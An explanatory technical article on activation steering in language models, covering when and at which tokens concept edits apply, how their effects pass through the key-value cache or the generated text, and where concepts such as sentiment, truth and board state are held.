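# Where and for how long to apply a concept edit while a language model generates text

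## What a concept edit is and when it can be applied

A concept edit is a change to a language model's internal state, made while the model is running, that sets one concept to a chosen value. The concept might be the sentiment of a text, the tense of a verb, or whether a reply refuses a request. The edit leaves the model's weights unchanged. Researchers usually classify such edits as activation steering or activation engineering. They use them to control what a model writes and to test whether a concept they can detect inside a model affects its output. A language model computes a new internal state for each word or piece of a word, so anyone making an edit has to decide where in the text to apply it and for how long.

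### One sentence, token by token

Suppose a person gives a model the prompt "The desserts were" and the model continues with "very bland." Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For simplicity, we'll count each word as one token and the full stop as another, which makes six in all.

Each token starts as a vector of numbers and passes through a stack of layers. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes each layer as taking in the vector, computing something from it and adding the result back, so the vector acts as a running total. The running total for one token at one layer is the token's hidden state, also called the residual stream activation. *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) describes a typical model as having 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. In such a model, the six tokens have 192 hidden states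 in total, and a concept edit could in principle change any of them. The edit layer is the layer that a person picks for the edit.

A layer has an attention part and a small feed-forward network. Attention brings in information from other tokens. The model computes a query from the current token, compares it with a key for each token so far, and uses the match to set how much of each token's value vector to mix in. The feed-forward network processes each token separately, so information moves between tokens only through attention. In these models, it moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. The state at "bland" can depend on "desserts", but not the reverse.

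Generation begins with the prefill, a single pass in which the model processes all three prompt tokens. From the last layer's state at "were" it computes probabilities for the next token and picks "very". Then come the decode steps. One pass processes "very" and yields "bland"; another processes "bland" and yields the full stop. The model does not recompute the earlier tokens each time, because it keeps their keys and values in a store, the key-value cache, and the query of each new token attends over that store. (An edit can outlive its token by this route, since the layers above the edit compute their keys and values from the changed state.)

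The model generates "very" from the hidden state at "were", which is a prompt token. An edit that starts with the first generated token therefore cannot change "very". The earliest word it can affect is "bland".

### Reading a concept and changing it

To find out what a hidden state holds about a concept, researchers train a probe, a small classifier or regressor that takes the hidden state as its input. The simplest kind is linear. It has a weight vector w and an offset b, and its reading of a hidden state h is

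r(h) = w·h + b

For a yes-or-no concept, a sigmoid function then turns the reading into a probability between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues trained sigmoid probes, without the offset, to tell true answers from false ones on 5,918 question-answer pairs. They probed the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel units in a layer's attention part, instead of the whole hidden state. Their best probe was right on 83.3% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes on many other heads did no better than guessing.

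The most common way to change the concept is the additive edit. It takes a fixed steering vector v and a strength α, and adds their product to the state:

h′ = h + αv

The steering vector v may be the probe's weight vector w, or the average hidden state over examples that show the concept minus the average over examples that do not. Either way, r(h′) = r(h) + α(w·v), so the probe's reading moves by the same amount whether the concept was absent or already strong. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) counts this among the major limitations of additive steering, because the change does not depend on how much of the behaviour the model already shows in a given context, and so the strength α alone does not determine the result.

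A set-value edit starts from the reading that the person wants. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, pose it as a search problem: among all states for which the probe gives the target value c, find the one closest to the current state. For a linear probe and ordinary Euclidean distance, a short argument gives the answer. Any change d to the hidden state moves the reading by w·d, so d has to satisfy w·d = c − r(h). Whatever part of d lies at right angles to w makes the change longer and leaves the reading where it was, so the shortest d points along w. Putting d = kw gives k‖w‖² = c − r(h), and hence

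h′ = h + ((c − r(h)) / ‖w‖²) w

With w = (3, 4), b = 0 and h = (1, 1), the probe's reading is 7. To bring the reading to 2, the edit adds −0.2 times w to h, which changes h to (0.4, 0.2). If the reading had already been 2, the edit would have left h unchanged. For a sigmoid probe, the target c is the log-odds of the desired probability p, ln(p / (1 − p)), so reaching a probability of exactly 1 would require an infinitely large edit.

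Laguna and colleagues also allow nonlinear probes, which generally have no such formula. They run an optimiser that minimises the probe's error plus the distance from the original state. A weight sets how strictly the new state must meet the target.

The set-value formula guarantees only the probe's reading at the edit layer. If the later layers don't use the direction w, the output stays the same even if the reading hits its target exactly. Laguna and colleagues therefore measure what they call intervenability, the average drop in the error of the model's final prediction when they edit its state towards given concept values.

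### From one reading to many

The models in that work are classifiers, so the question of timing does not arise. In one example, a doctor looks at a chest X-ray and corrects the findings, say by marking a fracture. The network has computed one internal representation of the image, and the edit changes it once to produce one revised prediction.

A sentiment probe gives six readings on the dessert sentence. At "The" there is almost no evidence of sentiment, and at "bland" the sentiment is clear. Suppose a person sets the reading at "were" to strongly positive. The model then picks its next word, "very", and computes a new hidden state there from that token and whatever attention retrieves from the cache. The formula guarantees the reading only at "were", so the person can either rely on that edit to carry over or edit again.

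Li and colleagues trained their probes on activations from the last token of a complete question and answer, but applied the resulting directions while the model was still generating the answer. This works only to the extent that the concept has a similar direction at both positions, and high probe accuracy on finished answers is not direct evidence that it does.

### The gate and the standard schedules

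A schedule is the rule that says at which tokens an edit applies and how strongly. The simplest way to write one down is with a gate mₜ, which is 1 if the edit applies at token t and 0 if it does not. The two edits then become

additive: hₜ′ = hₜ + mₜ αv

set-value: hₜ′ = hₜ + mₜ ((c − r(hₜ)) / ‖w‖²) w

Four gates, or schedules for when to apply the edit, are standard. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested all four with additive edits on two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat, and limited each answer to 32 tokens. For each gate, they set the maximum strength to the smallest value at which most outputs began to turn corrupt or incoherent. In the table, n is the number of prompt tokens.

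| Schedule | Gate is 1 when | In the example | Maximum strength, Gemma | Maximum strength, LLaMA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | t = n | "were" | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | t ≤ n | "The desserts were" | 5 | 5 |
| All generated tokens | t > n | "very bland." | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | always | the whole sentence | 3 | 3 |

The effect of a vector at a given strength evidently depends on the schedule. Gemma could be steered ten times as strongly at the last prompt token as across the whole prompt, and LLaMA2 sixteen times as strongly. More surprisingly, both models could be steered as strongly on every generated token as on a single prompt token. Perhaps 32 tokens are too few for the damage to build up. The values are round numbers that one group chose by trial for one kind of steering vector, and they have not been replicated.

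A one-time edit is confined to the prompt or to the first few steps of the answer. An every-step edit is applied to every generated token, and may also cover the prompt. Both add so little computation that it is a poor reason to prefer either. Wu estimates that adding a steering vector raises the computation per token by about 0.0002% in a model of 7 billion parameters, while methods that edit only prompt tokens add essentially nothing once generation is under way. However, a one-time edit in the prompt lasts only if the software caches the results of processing the prompt. Software that recomputes the whole text at each step has to repeat the edit in every pass, or the edit will be missing from the second token onward.

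The gate can also be set during generation. In a selective edit, a rule chooses which tokens to edit, often based on the hidden state. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) treats the total amount of steering as fixed and uses a per-token gate to determine when to apply it. One of its two gates steers the tokens least aligned with the target.

Strength can also vary by token, so that α becomes αₜ. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) argue for this in *Steer Like the LLM*. They ran the same response through a model with and without a written instruction in the prompt, then subtracted the hidden states. In Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction to be sycophantic shifted the states strongly at some tokens and barely at others, and other attributes and models behaved similarly. Most additive methods don't reproduce this variation because their strength is constant. Heyman and Vandeputte raise the same objection to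 methods that adjust the strength until the concept is equally present at every token, and it seems to apply to a set-value edit with one target for the whole text. Their paper is an unreplicated preprint, and it is an open question whether a good edit has to resemble a prompt.

### History: how early methods chose

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) gave steering vectors their name in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. For each sentence in their tests, they used gradient descent to find a vector that would make a small, 12-layer GPT-2 model reproduce it. They compared adding the vector only at the first time step with adding it at every time step, and scored the output with BLEU-4, a measure of word overlap on which 100 means a perfect match. When they added the vector at layer 6, the first step alone scored 99.80 and every step scored 100. When they added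 it at all layers at once, the scores were 91.72 and 100.

So a single early edit can determine a whole sentence. But the search fitted each vector to one sentence under one schedule, making it far more specific than a direction for "positive", so further evidence is needed to show that the result applies to concept edits. In a concept edit from the same paper, the researchers took an offset between 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews and added it to a sentence's own vector, again at the first step only. With the offset at 1.5 times its size, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty", but at 1.0 times the sentence did not change.

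In June 2023 Li and colleagues instead repeated their edit at each next-token prediction until the answer was complete. They shifted the output of each selected attention head along that head's truthful direction, by a multiple of the output's standard deviation in that direction. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, the edit raised the truthfulness of the chat model Alpaca from 32.5% to 65.1%.

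Activation addition followed two months later, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023). The researchers run the model on a pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtract the hidden states position by position. They then scale the result and add it to the hidden states of the user's prompt, starting at the first position. The edit covers as many positions as the longer of the two contrasting prompts, though later papers sometimes describe it as an edit to the first token. At the first position the difference is actually zero, because both contrasting prompts open with the same marker. The researchers chose the front more for convenience than because of any finding. An appendix reports that edits at later positions steered more strongly, though an edit to the very last position reliably broke the syntax. The researchers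 guess that this happens because the model can't work such a late addition into its usual attention processing.

Contrastive activation addition followed in December 2023, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues). The paper built each vector from many pairs of multiple-choice questions that differ only in the final answer letter, averaging the difference in hidden state at that letter. It then added the vector at every position after the prompt, but not in the prompt itself, so a direction measured at one token was applied throughout a free-form answer. This shifted the behaviours tested, although larger multipliers made the text worse. In the same month, *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) added its vector only at the final token position. That phrase is ambiguous, because the newest token is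 the final one at every decode step. Software that applies the rule afresh in each pass will edit the last prompt token and then every generated token.

The same method name can now refer to different schedules. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) sets out to follow the contrastive activation addition of Panickssery and colleagues and uses the same name, but it adds the vector at every token position, while the original did not add it to the prompt.

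## How an edit at one token affects later tokens

A one-time edit is useful only if its effect continues at later tokens. The model builds a new hidden state for each token, layer by layer, starting from the token's embedding (the fixed vector that represents it), so the edited vector does not carry over directly. The edit can still influence later hidden states through the keys and values cached for the edited token, or through the words the model has picked since the edit.

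### The cache and the text

Suppose someone edits the hidden state at "were" in "The desserts were" as it leaves layer 20 of a 32-layer model. The remaining twelve layers then compute and cache keys and values for "were" from the edited state, and later tokens attend to them, a path called the cache route.

The changed state also changes the probabilities for the next word at the last layer, so the model may pick "delicious" where it would have picked "very". This is the text route, in which the chosen word becomes part of the text and affects the rest of the answer just as it would if the user had typed it. Restoring the original keys and values at "were" would not change "delicious" back to "very".

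The location of an edit determines whether it can affect later tokens through the cache, the generated text, or both. An edit at "desserts" can at first affect the answer only through the cache, because the prompt already supplies the next word and the model never picks one from that state. Once the edit has changed a word in the answer, that word can also affect later tokens. An edit to the output of the last layer can affect later tokens only through the text, because no layer remains to compute keys and values from it.

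In an ordinary run, the two routes soon mix. A changed key at "were" alters the state at a later token, which may change the word the model picks there. The later token also stores its own keys and values, which carry some of the edit's effect indirectly.

### Why a probe at the edit layer misses the cached effect

Write h(ℓ, i) for the hidden state of token i as it leaves layer ℓ, and h(0, i) for its embedding. The next layer computes

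u = h(ℓ, i) + Attention(h(ℓ, 1), …, h(ℓ, i))

h(ℓ+1, i) = u + FeedForward(u)

Zhu and Zhu (2026) give the same two steps in *One Token Can Be Enough*, but number each state by the layer it enters. Each state depends only on states one layer below, at the same token or an earlier one.

If we edit h(L, t) and keep the text fixed, h(L, i) stays the same for any later token i. The token's embedding is unchanged because the word is the same, and each layer up to L computes its states only from embeddings or earlier layers' states, which the edit doesn't change. The first state that can differ is h(L+1, i), because the attention in layer L+1 uses a key and a value computed from the edited h(L, t).

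A probe at the edit layer therefore gives the same reading at every later token, however strongly the cached edit affects the output. Unchanged readings there don't show that the edit has worn off. The cached effect can be measured with a probe at a higher layer or from the output probabilities.

In free generation, the words can also differ, and new words change the states at every layer. If the edit-layer readings at later tokens still differ from those of an unedited run after a single-layer edit has ended, the difference must have come through the text. The edit-layer probe is therefore a good way to measure the effect that passes through the text, as long as the comparison covers enough samples to average out chance differences in wording.

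A set-value edit applied at every step can hit its target at every token and still overshoot in the output. The size of each correction is c − r(h), where c is the target and r(h) is the reading at the edit layer. If the target is 2 and the reading at every later token would be 7 before correction, the edit lowers the reading by 5 at each of those tokens, even though the layers above already draw on the corrected keys and values of all earlier tokens.

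When a person edits several layers, the lowest edited layer sets the boundary up to which later tokens keep their original states. If the person edits "were" after layers 10 and 20, later tokens keep their original states up to layer 10 and can differ from layer 11 on. A probe at layer 20 on those tokens picks up the cached effect of the layer-10 edit, but not that of the layer-20 edit. A set-value edit at layer 20 would also account for the layer-10 edit. With edits at every layer, as in one of the GPT-2 tests by Subramani and colleagues, almost nothing lies below the boundary.

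### When an edited token can stand in for a prompt token

Written instructions also reach later tokens through the cache. Zhu and Zhu ask whether editing a token already in the text could have the same effect as adding a new one.

They begin with a single attention head. For a query q, the head gives each earlier token j the weight aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d), where d is the length of the key vectors, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

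o = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ

Suppose we add a prompt token p after the last input token, n. This adds a_p v_p to the numerator and a_p to the denominator. To get the same output without p, the edited token n needs a weight of a_n + a_p and a value equal to the weighted average of v_n and v_p. If a_n is 3 and a_p is 1, the weight has to rise to 4 and the value has to move a quarter of the way from v_n to v_p.

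The difficulty is that an edit adds one vector r to the hidden state, and this shifts the key and the value together. With W_K and W_V for the matrices that turn a hidden state into a key and a value, r has to satisfy two equations at once:

W_V r = (a_p / (aₙ + a_p)) (v_p − vₙ)

q·W_K r = √d ln((aₙ + a_p) / aₙ)

Zhu and Zhu prove that a solution exists if some direction in the hidden state changes the match between key and query without changing the value. The edit can first set the value correctly, then move the hidden state along that direction until the attention weight is also correct. This condition is usually easy to meet for one head, because a head's value vector usually has far fewer dimensions than the hidden state, so many directions leave it unchanged.

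This match is for one query, and each later token has its own. The match still holds exactly if the new query differs from the original only in directions perpendicular to both the difference between the keys of p and n and the shift that the edit makes in n's key. If keys have 128 dimensions, this leaves at least 126 dimensions in which the query can vary. Outside that set, the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. Each further prompt token usually adds a direction in which the query can't change without breaking the exact match, so a long instruction is harder to imitate than a short one. Editing more tokens usually adds such directions too, which makes the match less robust.

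Measurements on 100 examples with OLMo 3 7B, an open model, agreed with this account. The number of free dimensions fell as prompt tokens or edited tokens increased, and the errors tended to grow. In one test, the researchers fitted an edit at four tokens to imitate four prompt tokens, then moved the query away from the matching set. The error was very small at the set and rose with distance from it. These tests used the model's real attention, including the position encoding and normalisation that the proofs leave out.

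The proofs also hold the hidden states of the context fixed, which excludes most of what happens in a real run. Both an added prompt token and an edit change the states of later tokens, and therefore the queries and keys in higher layers. The generated words also diverge, whereas the theorem compares both cases on the same continuation. The theorem covers only one layer at a time, and within that layer a single vector r must work for all the heads. Such a vector may not exist.

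The result shows that one edited token can give a head what an extra prompt token would have given it, but it doesn't show that ordinary steering vectors do this. Zhu and Zhu compared their constructed r with a conventional steering vector for safety, made from the difference between two averages, and found a positive cosine similarity at every layer they evaluated. They call the two "highly correlated" in the main text but claim only partial alignment in the appendix, which is the safer reading. The paper is a preprint that nobody has replicated.

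### Exchanging many weak edits for one strong edit

In the same setting, suppose one schedule adds λr at every token in a set S, while another adds βr only at a single token j in S. We can then calculate how large β must be for a later token to get the same contribution from the cache under both schedules.

If the attention weights stayed where they were before the edit, each edited token would contribute its share of the attention times the vector added to its value. The whole set would add λW_V r times the share of S, and the single token would add βW_V r times the share of j. The two are equal when

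β* = λ · Σaᵢ / aⱼ

where the sum runs over the tokens in S. Take λ = 0.1, and suppose the tokens in S receive 0.6 of the attention in total while token j receives 0.05. Then β* = 0.1 × 0.6 / 0.05 = 1.2, so the single edit has to be twelve times as strong as each of the weak ones. Twelve tokens with 0.05 each would give this result, and whenever the weights are equal, β* is just λ times the number of tokens. If token j received 0.3 of the attention, a strength of 0.2 would do. A single edit is cheapest at a token that later tokens attend to heavily.

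The exchange is not exact, because adding r also shifts the keys and so changes the attention weights. Let c = q·W_K r / √d be the change in a token's attention score from adding r once, and let D be the largest distance between any two of the original values. Zhu and Zhu show that the two outputs differ by at most

(|c| / 4) · [D(|λ| + |β|) + (λ² + β²)‖W_V r‖]

When c is zero, the match is perfect. Otherwise, strong edits add disproportionately to the mismatch because their strengths are squared. In the example, λ² is 0.01 and β² is 1.44, so nearly all of the last term comes from the single strong edit.

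To test the rate, Zhu and Zhu added a vector at strength 0.1 to 128 positions in OLMo 3 7B, on harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They compared the attention output with that of single edits at various strengths. A single edit at strength β* gave the smallest average difference of the strengths they tried.

Using β* to choose a strength would be unwise, because each later token spreads its attention differently, so no single β is right for all of them, and the share of S keeps changing as the answer grows. The formula also leaves out the text route. An every-step edit directly changes the state from which the model picks each word, whereas a past edit at one token does not. Zhu and Zhu chose strengths by their effect on behaviour, and report that edits at one to five tokens often kept much of the control of an every-step edit. They add that matching an every-step edit perfectly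 might also reproduce the harm it does to the model's other abilities.

The strength limits that Gao and colleagues found only partly fit the exchange rate. The limit was much higher for a single prompt token than for the whole prompt, roughly as expected if damage depends on the total contribution from the cache. But the limit was just as high for edits at every generated token, which β* does not explain.

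### Replaying finished text with and without the edits

The attention analysis shows how an edit could affect later tokens through the cache. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) measures the size of that effect with a fixed-text replay, which runs the same finished text through a model once with the edits on and once with them off. Because the text is identical in both runs, any difference at a token that doesn't directly follow an edit has come through the cache.

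The model was Qwen3-1.7B, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. It often checks a result in a new paragraph that opens with "Wait" or "But". Vitenko's edit makes these checks less frequent by adding a fixed vector, with the same norm as the hidden state, to the hidden state at paragraph breaks after layer 20 of 28. Vitenko made the vector using two auxiliary models, one that describes a hidden state in words and one that turns a description back into a state. Vitenko rewrote descriptions that predicted a check so that they predicted the next step of the solution, then averaged the resulting differences between states.

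The replay covered 789 answers to hard questions, 1.93 million tokens in total. Vitenko compared each token's probability in the two runs.

| Tokens | How the edit reaches them | Median probability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Directly after an edited break (about 1%) | From the edited state itself | 793 |
| All others | Through the cache only | 1.00 |

Among the other tokens, 99.1% of the ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2, and only 30 ratios in the whole test exceeded 10.

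A ratio of 793 would raise a word's probability from 0.05% to about 40%. The edit therefore has a very large effect on how the next paragraph opens, but almost no effect on later text when the preceding words are held fixed. It still shortened the reasoning and removed nearly all the paragraphs that open with doubt. The natural explanation is that the edit affects later text through the words it changes. Once a paragraph begins with "Therefore" instead of "Wait", the model continues from "Therefore", which requires no lasting change in the cache.

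This is more convincing because the edited model wrote the answers, so they contain the words it favoured. If the cached edits had been shifting its choices much, those words would tend to be less likely with the edits off, and the typical ratio would be above 1.

Other features weaken it. Most words in a worked solution are easy to predict, and a word with a probability near 100% in both runs gives a ratio near 1 whatever the cache contains. The small percentage of tokens outside the 0.8 to 1.2 band still amounts to about 17,000, or about 22 per answer, and a few changed words in the right places can redirect an argument.

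These results don't show how edits behave in general. The contribution from the cache grows with the share of attention that goes to edited tokens, as the derivation of β* shows. In the replay, the edits touched roughly one token in a hundred, so if attention were spread evenly, only about 1% of it would go to edited tokens. If every generated token were edited, most of the attention could go to edited tokens. The edit in the replay also came late in the network, so only about a quarter of the layers computed keys and values from it. Vitenko suggests that the rarity of the edits may be why they don't build up. The evidence also comes from one small model, with one kind of edit, on mathematics problems, in an unreplicated preprint by a single researcher.

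### A case where the cache carries the edit

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) report a very different result in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a small bookkeeping task in which the model reads a list of moves and writes down the current state after each one. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves, so the model has to update it step by step.

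Shih and colleagues edited the hidden state at the token where the model had written a bit, so that it encoded the opposite value, and left the written token unchanged. When the model then applied the task's update rules, it computed the next state from the edited bit in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another (the rules are those of two mathematical groups with eight elements). Equally complex edits in random directions had this effect in about 2% of cases. If the text alone carried the bit forward, the model would have continued from the written value.

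When the researchers changed the upcoming move, the prediction also changed as the rules require, so the model was not just repeating an answer that the edit had planted. Under the first set of rules, with the edit at layer 12, most of the effect passed through a single attention link at layer 22, from the edited token to the position where the model predicts the next bit. Blocking that link removed 94% of the effect. Under the other rules, the effect was spread across more links. No single link accounted for more than 24% of it, and blocking a set of four removed 69% on average.

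Here the cache route overrides the visible text, but training on the task had taught these models to look back at this specific token for this information. A paragraph break in a mathematics solution has no such role. The difference between the two studies may depend on whether the model needs information from the edited token when it processes later ones. That would fit the exchange rate, but no experiment has compared the two settings directly.

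Shih and colleagues also let the model write the following states itself. Under the second set of rules, it followed the edited course in about 86% of cases at each of the next three states. By then the edit acts through both routes, because the first state written after the edit already contains the changed bit, and the model can read it there.

### Subtracting the vector at a later layer

An effect might also last because the model converts the added vector into another internal representation, such as one of the task it is doing. Shih and colleagues tested this with function vectors, which are steering vectors that summarise a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. They are made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate the task. The researchers added the vector at the final prompt token in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, then subtracted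 it at a later layer and left every other change in place.

If the layers in between had converted the vector into a separate representation, its effect should have survived the subtraction. In all fourteen cases with a clear initial steering effect, subtracting the vector early eliminated the task-specific part of that effect. Much of that part remained only when the subtraction happened late, starting at layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. At those layers, unrelated vectors of the same size also affected the answer, so even the effect that remained is weak evidence that the model had stored the task.

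This concerns persistence from layer to layer at one token, within one forward pass, and doesn't directly show whether an edit persists from one token to the next. Even if an edit's effect depends on the added vector through every later layer, the edit could still change the chosen word, which would then influence later tokens.

### Swapping the cache or the text

Zhu and Zhu say that their behavioural experiments do not show whether an early edit persists through an altered internal state or through the generated text. An experiment could distinguish these by varying the internal state and the text independently.

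For an edit at the last prompt token, a researcher can generate one answer with the edit and one without, and cut both off after, say, 50 tokens. The researcher then feeds each of these openings back into the model twice, once with the edit at the prompt token and once without it. In all four runs, the model continues freely with no further edits, and the researcher measures the concept only in the continuation.

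| | Opening written without the edit | Opening written with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Cache from a run without the edit | Baseline | Effect of the text alone |
| Cache from a run with the edit | Effect of the cache alone | Both together |

Suppose the edit is meant to produce refusals, and the model refuses in 20% of baseline runs and in 80% of runs where both the cache and the opening come from the edited run. If the edited opening with an unedited cache also gives about 80%, the text alone is enough to produce the effect. If that combination gives 20% and the unedited opening with an edited cache gives 80%, the cache alone is enough. Results could also fall in between. For example, the edited cache might matter only when the opening already leans toward refusal, and then the two separate effects would not add up to the joint effect.

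To produce the clean cache, the model has to process the whole opening again without the edit. Restoring only the edited token's keys and values isn't enough, because the edit also affected those of the 50 tokens after it. That partial restoration would still be a useful extra condition, since it would show how much of the edit's effect later tokens get directly from the edited token and how much reaches them through the tokens in between.

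The derivation for single-layer edits can be used to test the software. As long as two runs have identical text from the start, their hidden states at the edit layer must match at every token after the edited one, apart from rounding. If they don't, the software has also applied the edit to tokens it shouldn't have.

Vitenko's replay covers part of this design. It kept the text from the edited run and removed the edits from the cache, but it measured the probabilities of words already written instead of letting the model continue. It also had no runs that paired an edited cache with unedited text. Varying the length of the opening would be useful too, because a one-token opening would show whether a single changed word such as "Sorry" is enough to produce a refusal without edits in the cache.

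## Which tokens hold the concept

An edit to an earlier token affects later tokens through the cache only if the model reads the concept from the edited token. A probe alone can't show whether it does, because attention copies information forward. The sentiment of "bland" may be readable at the full stop and at many tokens after it, while the model uses only one or two of those tokens when it picks a word. A concept is localised if the model reads it from a few identifiable tokens, and diffuse if the model reads a little of it from each of many tokens.

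### Editing one position at a time

The usual test is activation patching, which requires two prompts of the same length that differ in the concept. The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and stores every hidden state, then runs it on the second with one hidden state replaced by the stored state from the same token position and layer. The researcher records how far this moves the output towards the first prompt's output. Repeating this for every token and layer shows where the concept matters.

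Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prompted LLaMA-2-13B to label statements as TRUE or FALSE. "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is false, and replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto" makes it true. Swapping the model's hidden state at the city's name between the two versions changed the answer, presumably because that state identifies the city. A swap at the prompt's last token also worked, since the state there already encodes the answer. Swaps over the statement's last word and full stop also affected the answer, and Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model stores the truth of the whole statement there.

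A swap replaces the whole hidden state, including parts unrelated to the concept. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) also used a narrower version that replaces only the state's component along one direction. This is a set-value edit whose target comes from the other prompt, so the test can use the same kind of edit used in practice.

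Testing one position at a time can miss a concept that the model stores at two positions. If either copy is enough to produce the answer, editing only one leaves the answer unchanged, so both tokens look irrelevant. The remedy is to also edit tokens in groups.

### Truth at the end of a statement

Having found the end of the statement, Marks and Tegmark trained probes there and added the probes' directions to the states at those tokens. They trained on one kind of statement, such as the locations of cities, and tested on another, the meanings of Spanish words. Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). They scored an edit that should make false statements look true by

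effect = (D_edited − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

An effect of 0 means that the edit did nothing, and an effect of 1 means that it made the model label false statements "true" as confidently as it labels true ones. For example, if D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones without the edit, an edit that raises D to 0.3 for false statements has an effect of 0.75.

For LLaMA-2-13B with probes trained on cities, the direction from logistic regression had an effect of 0.13, compared with 0.77 for the difference between the average true and average false states. The two probes were about equally accurate on the Spanish statements, and the edits were at the same tokens. So a well-chosen token and an accurate probe don't guarantee a working edit. Marks and Tegmark explain that logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid interference from other features, which improves classification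 but moves the direction away from the one the model uses.

Conversely, a probe trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance at recognising truth on some datasets, yet its difference-of-averages direction had an effect of 0.70. The test makes this direction look better than it is, though, because likelihood and truth correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements.

Where the concept is held also depends on the model and the text. In LLaMA-2-70B, patching showed that information about truth was concentrated at the end of statements about cities, but not at the end of statements about Spanish words. Adding truth directions at the end of the Spanish statements still shifted the model toward treating false statements as true, with effects from 0.54 to 0.81. Perhaps this worked because the edit changed several states at once, or because the model can use a truth signal at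 the full stop when processing later tokens, even if it doesn't normally put one there.

### Sentiment at commas

Language models represent sentiment partly at words such as "bland" and "tasty". Tigges and colleagues fitted a sentiment direction to the hidden states at adjectives in short film reviews, then looked for the tokens from which models use it. In one task, they gave Pythia-2.8B a story in which one person loves parties and another hates them, and had it predict how one of them would feel about an invitation. They swapped in values from a story with the preferences reversed, while holding the model's attention pattern fixed so that attention couldn't shift away from the changed tokens.

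| What they swapped | Change in the model's preference for the correct answer |
|---|---|
| The whole phrase, with its comma | −75% |
| The words before the comma only | −38% |
| The comma only | −37% |

The commas, which have no sentiment of their own, mattered as much as all the words before them. In a version with full stops, the punctuation mattered more when the answer was further away. Swapping the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of swapping the phrases when no filler text followed each phrase, and 1.15 times the effect with 22 tokens of filler.

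The pattern also appears in real film reviews. Tigges and colleagues took reviews that contain a comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100% (guessing would give 50%). Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer cut accuracy to 62%. Removing it only at commas cut accuracy to 82%, nearly half as large a drop. The gap between the model's scores for the two answers, a finer measure, shrank by 71% when they removed the direction everywhere and by 18% when they removed it only at commas, so by this measure commas account for about a quarter of the effect.

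An edit at the adjective can therefore leave an old copy of the sentiment at the comma. This happens when the edit comes after the layer at which the model copies the sentiment to the comma, and correcting the concept then requires editing both tokens. If the edit comes before that layer, the model copies the new value to the comma.

### Board state at the latest move

The earliest of these cases is Othello-GPT, a small 8-layer model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Each token is one move, and the model is never given the board. Still, a nonlinear probe on the hidden state at a move classified each square as empty, black or white with an error rate as low as 1.7%.

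To test whether the model uses this board, the researchers changed the colour of one disc in the hidden state at the latest move, which predicts the next move. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed as errors. The edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. It worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

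The edit changed only one token, but it had to be repeated from layer 4 to layer 8 because the states at earlier moves still hold the old board, and attention brings that information back into the edited token. In one example, a probe one layer above the first edit showed the disc in its original colour again, and the new colour stayed only after further edits. However, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, a 2023 follow-up, replaced this scheme with an edit to a single layer, so repetition may not always be necessary.

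In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a linear probe for black and white was right on at most 75% of squares. Accuracy rose to as much as 99.6% when they relabelled the discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. These labels change with the turn, which complicates scheduling an edit. Their edit, which adds the matching vector at each layer, was simpler than the original method and left about as many errors (0.10).

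Because the players alternate, the same direction means "black" at one move and "white" at the next. Adding a fixed vector at every token would therefore push a disc toward opposite colors on successive moves. To keep the disc black, the edit has to alternate between the two directions.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, published in 2025, describes the model as first updating its internal representation of the board and then using it to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues had found that, from about the middle of the game, the model sometimes computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where its whole board became correct. Edits to the board representation in late games still left only 0.112 errors on average, so the model apparently still uses it there.

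### Tense and aspect at verbs

In Othello, every token updates the same board, but in an ordinary sentence a grammatical concept may matter at only one or two words. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) studied tense and aspect in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Tense places an event in the past, present or future. Aspect describes how it unfolds, as in the difference between "she drives", "she is driving" and "she has driven".

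The dataset had 1,543 labelled sentences for training and 281 for testing. Each sentence's pooled state was the sum of its tokens' hidden states divided by the square root of the number of tokens. Linear probes on these pooled states reached F1 scores (maximum 1) of 1.0 for tense and 0.98 for aspect in both models. Probes on the last token alone did slightly worse.

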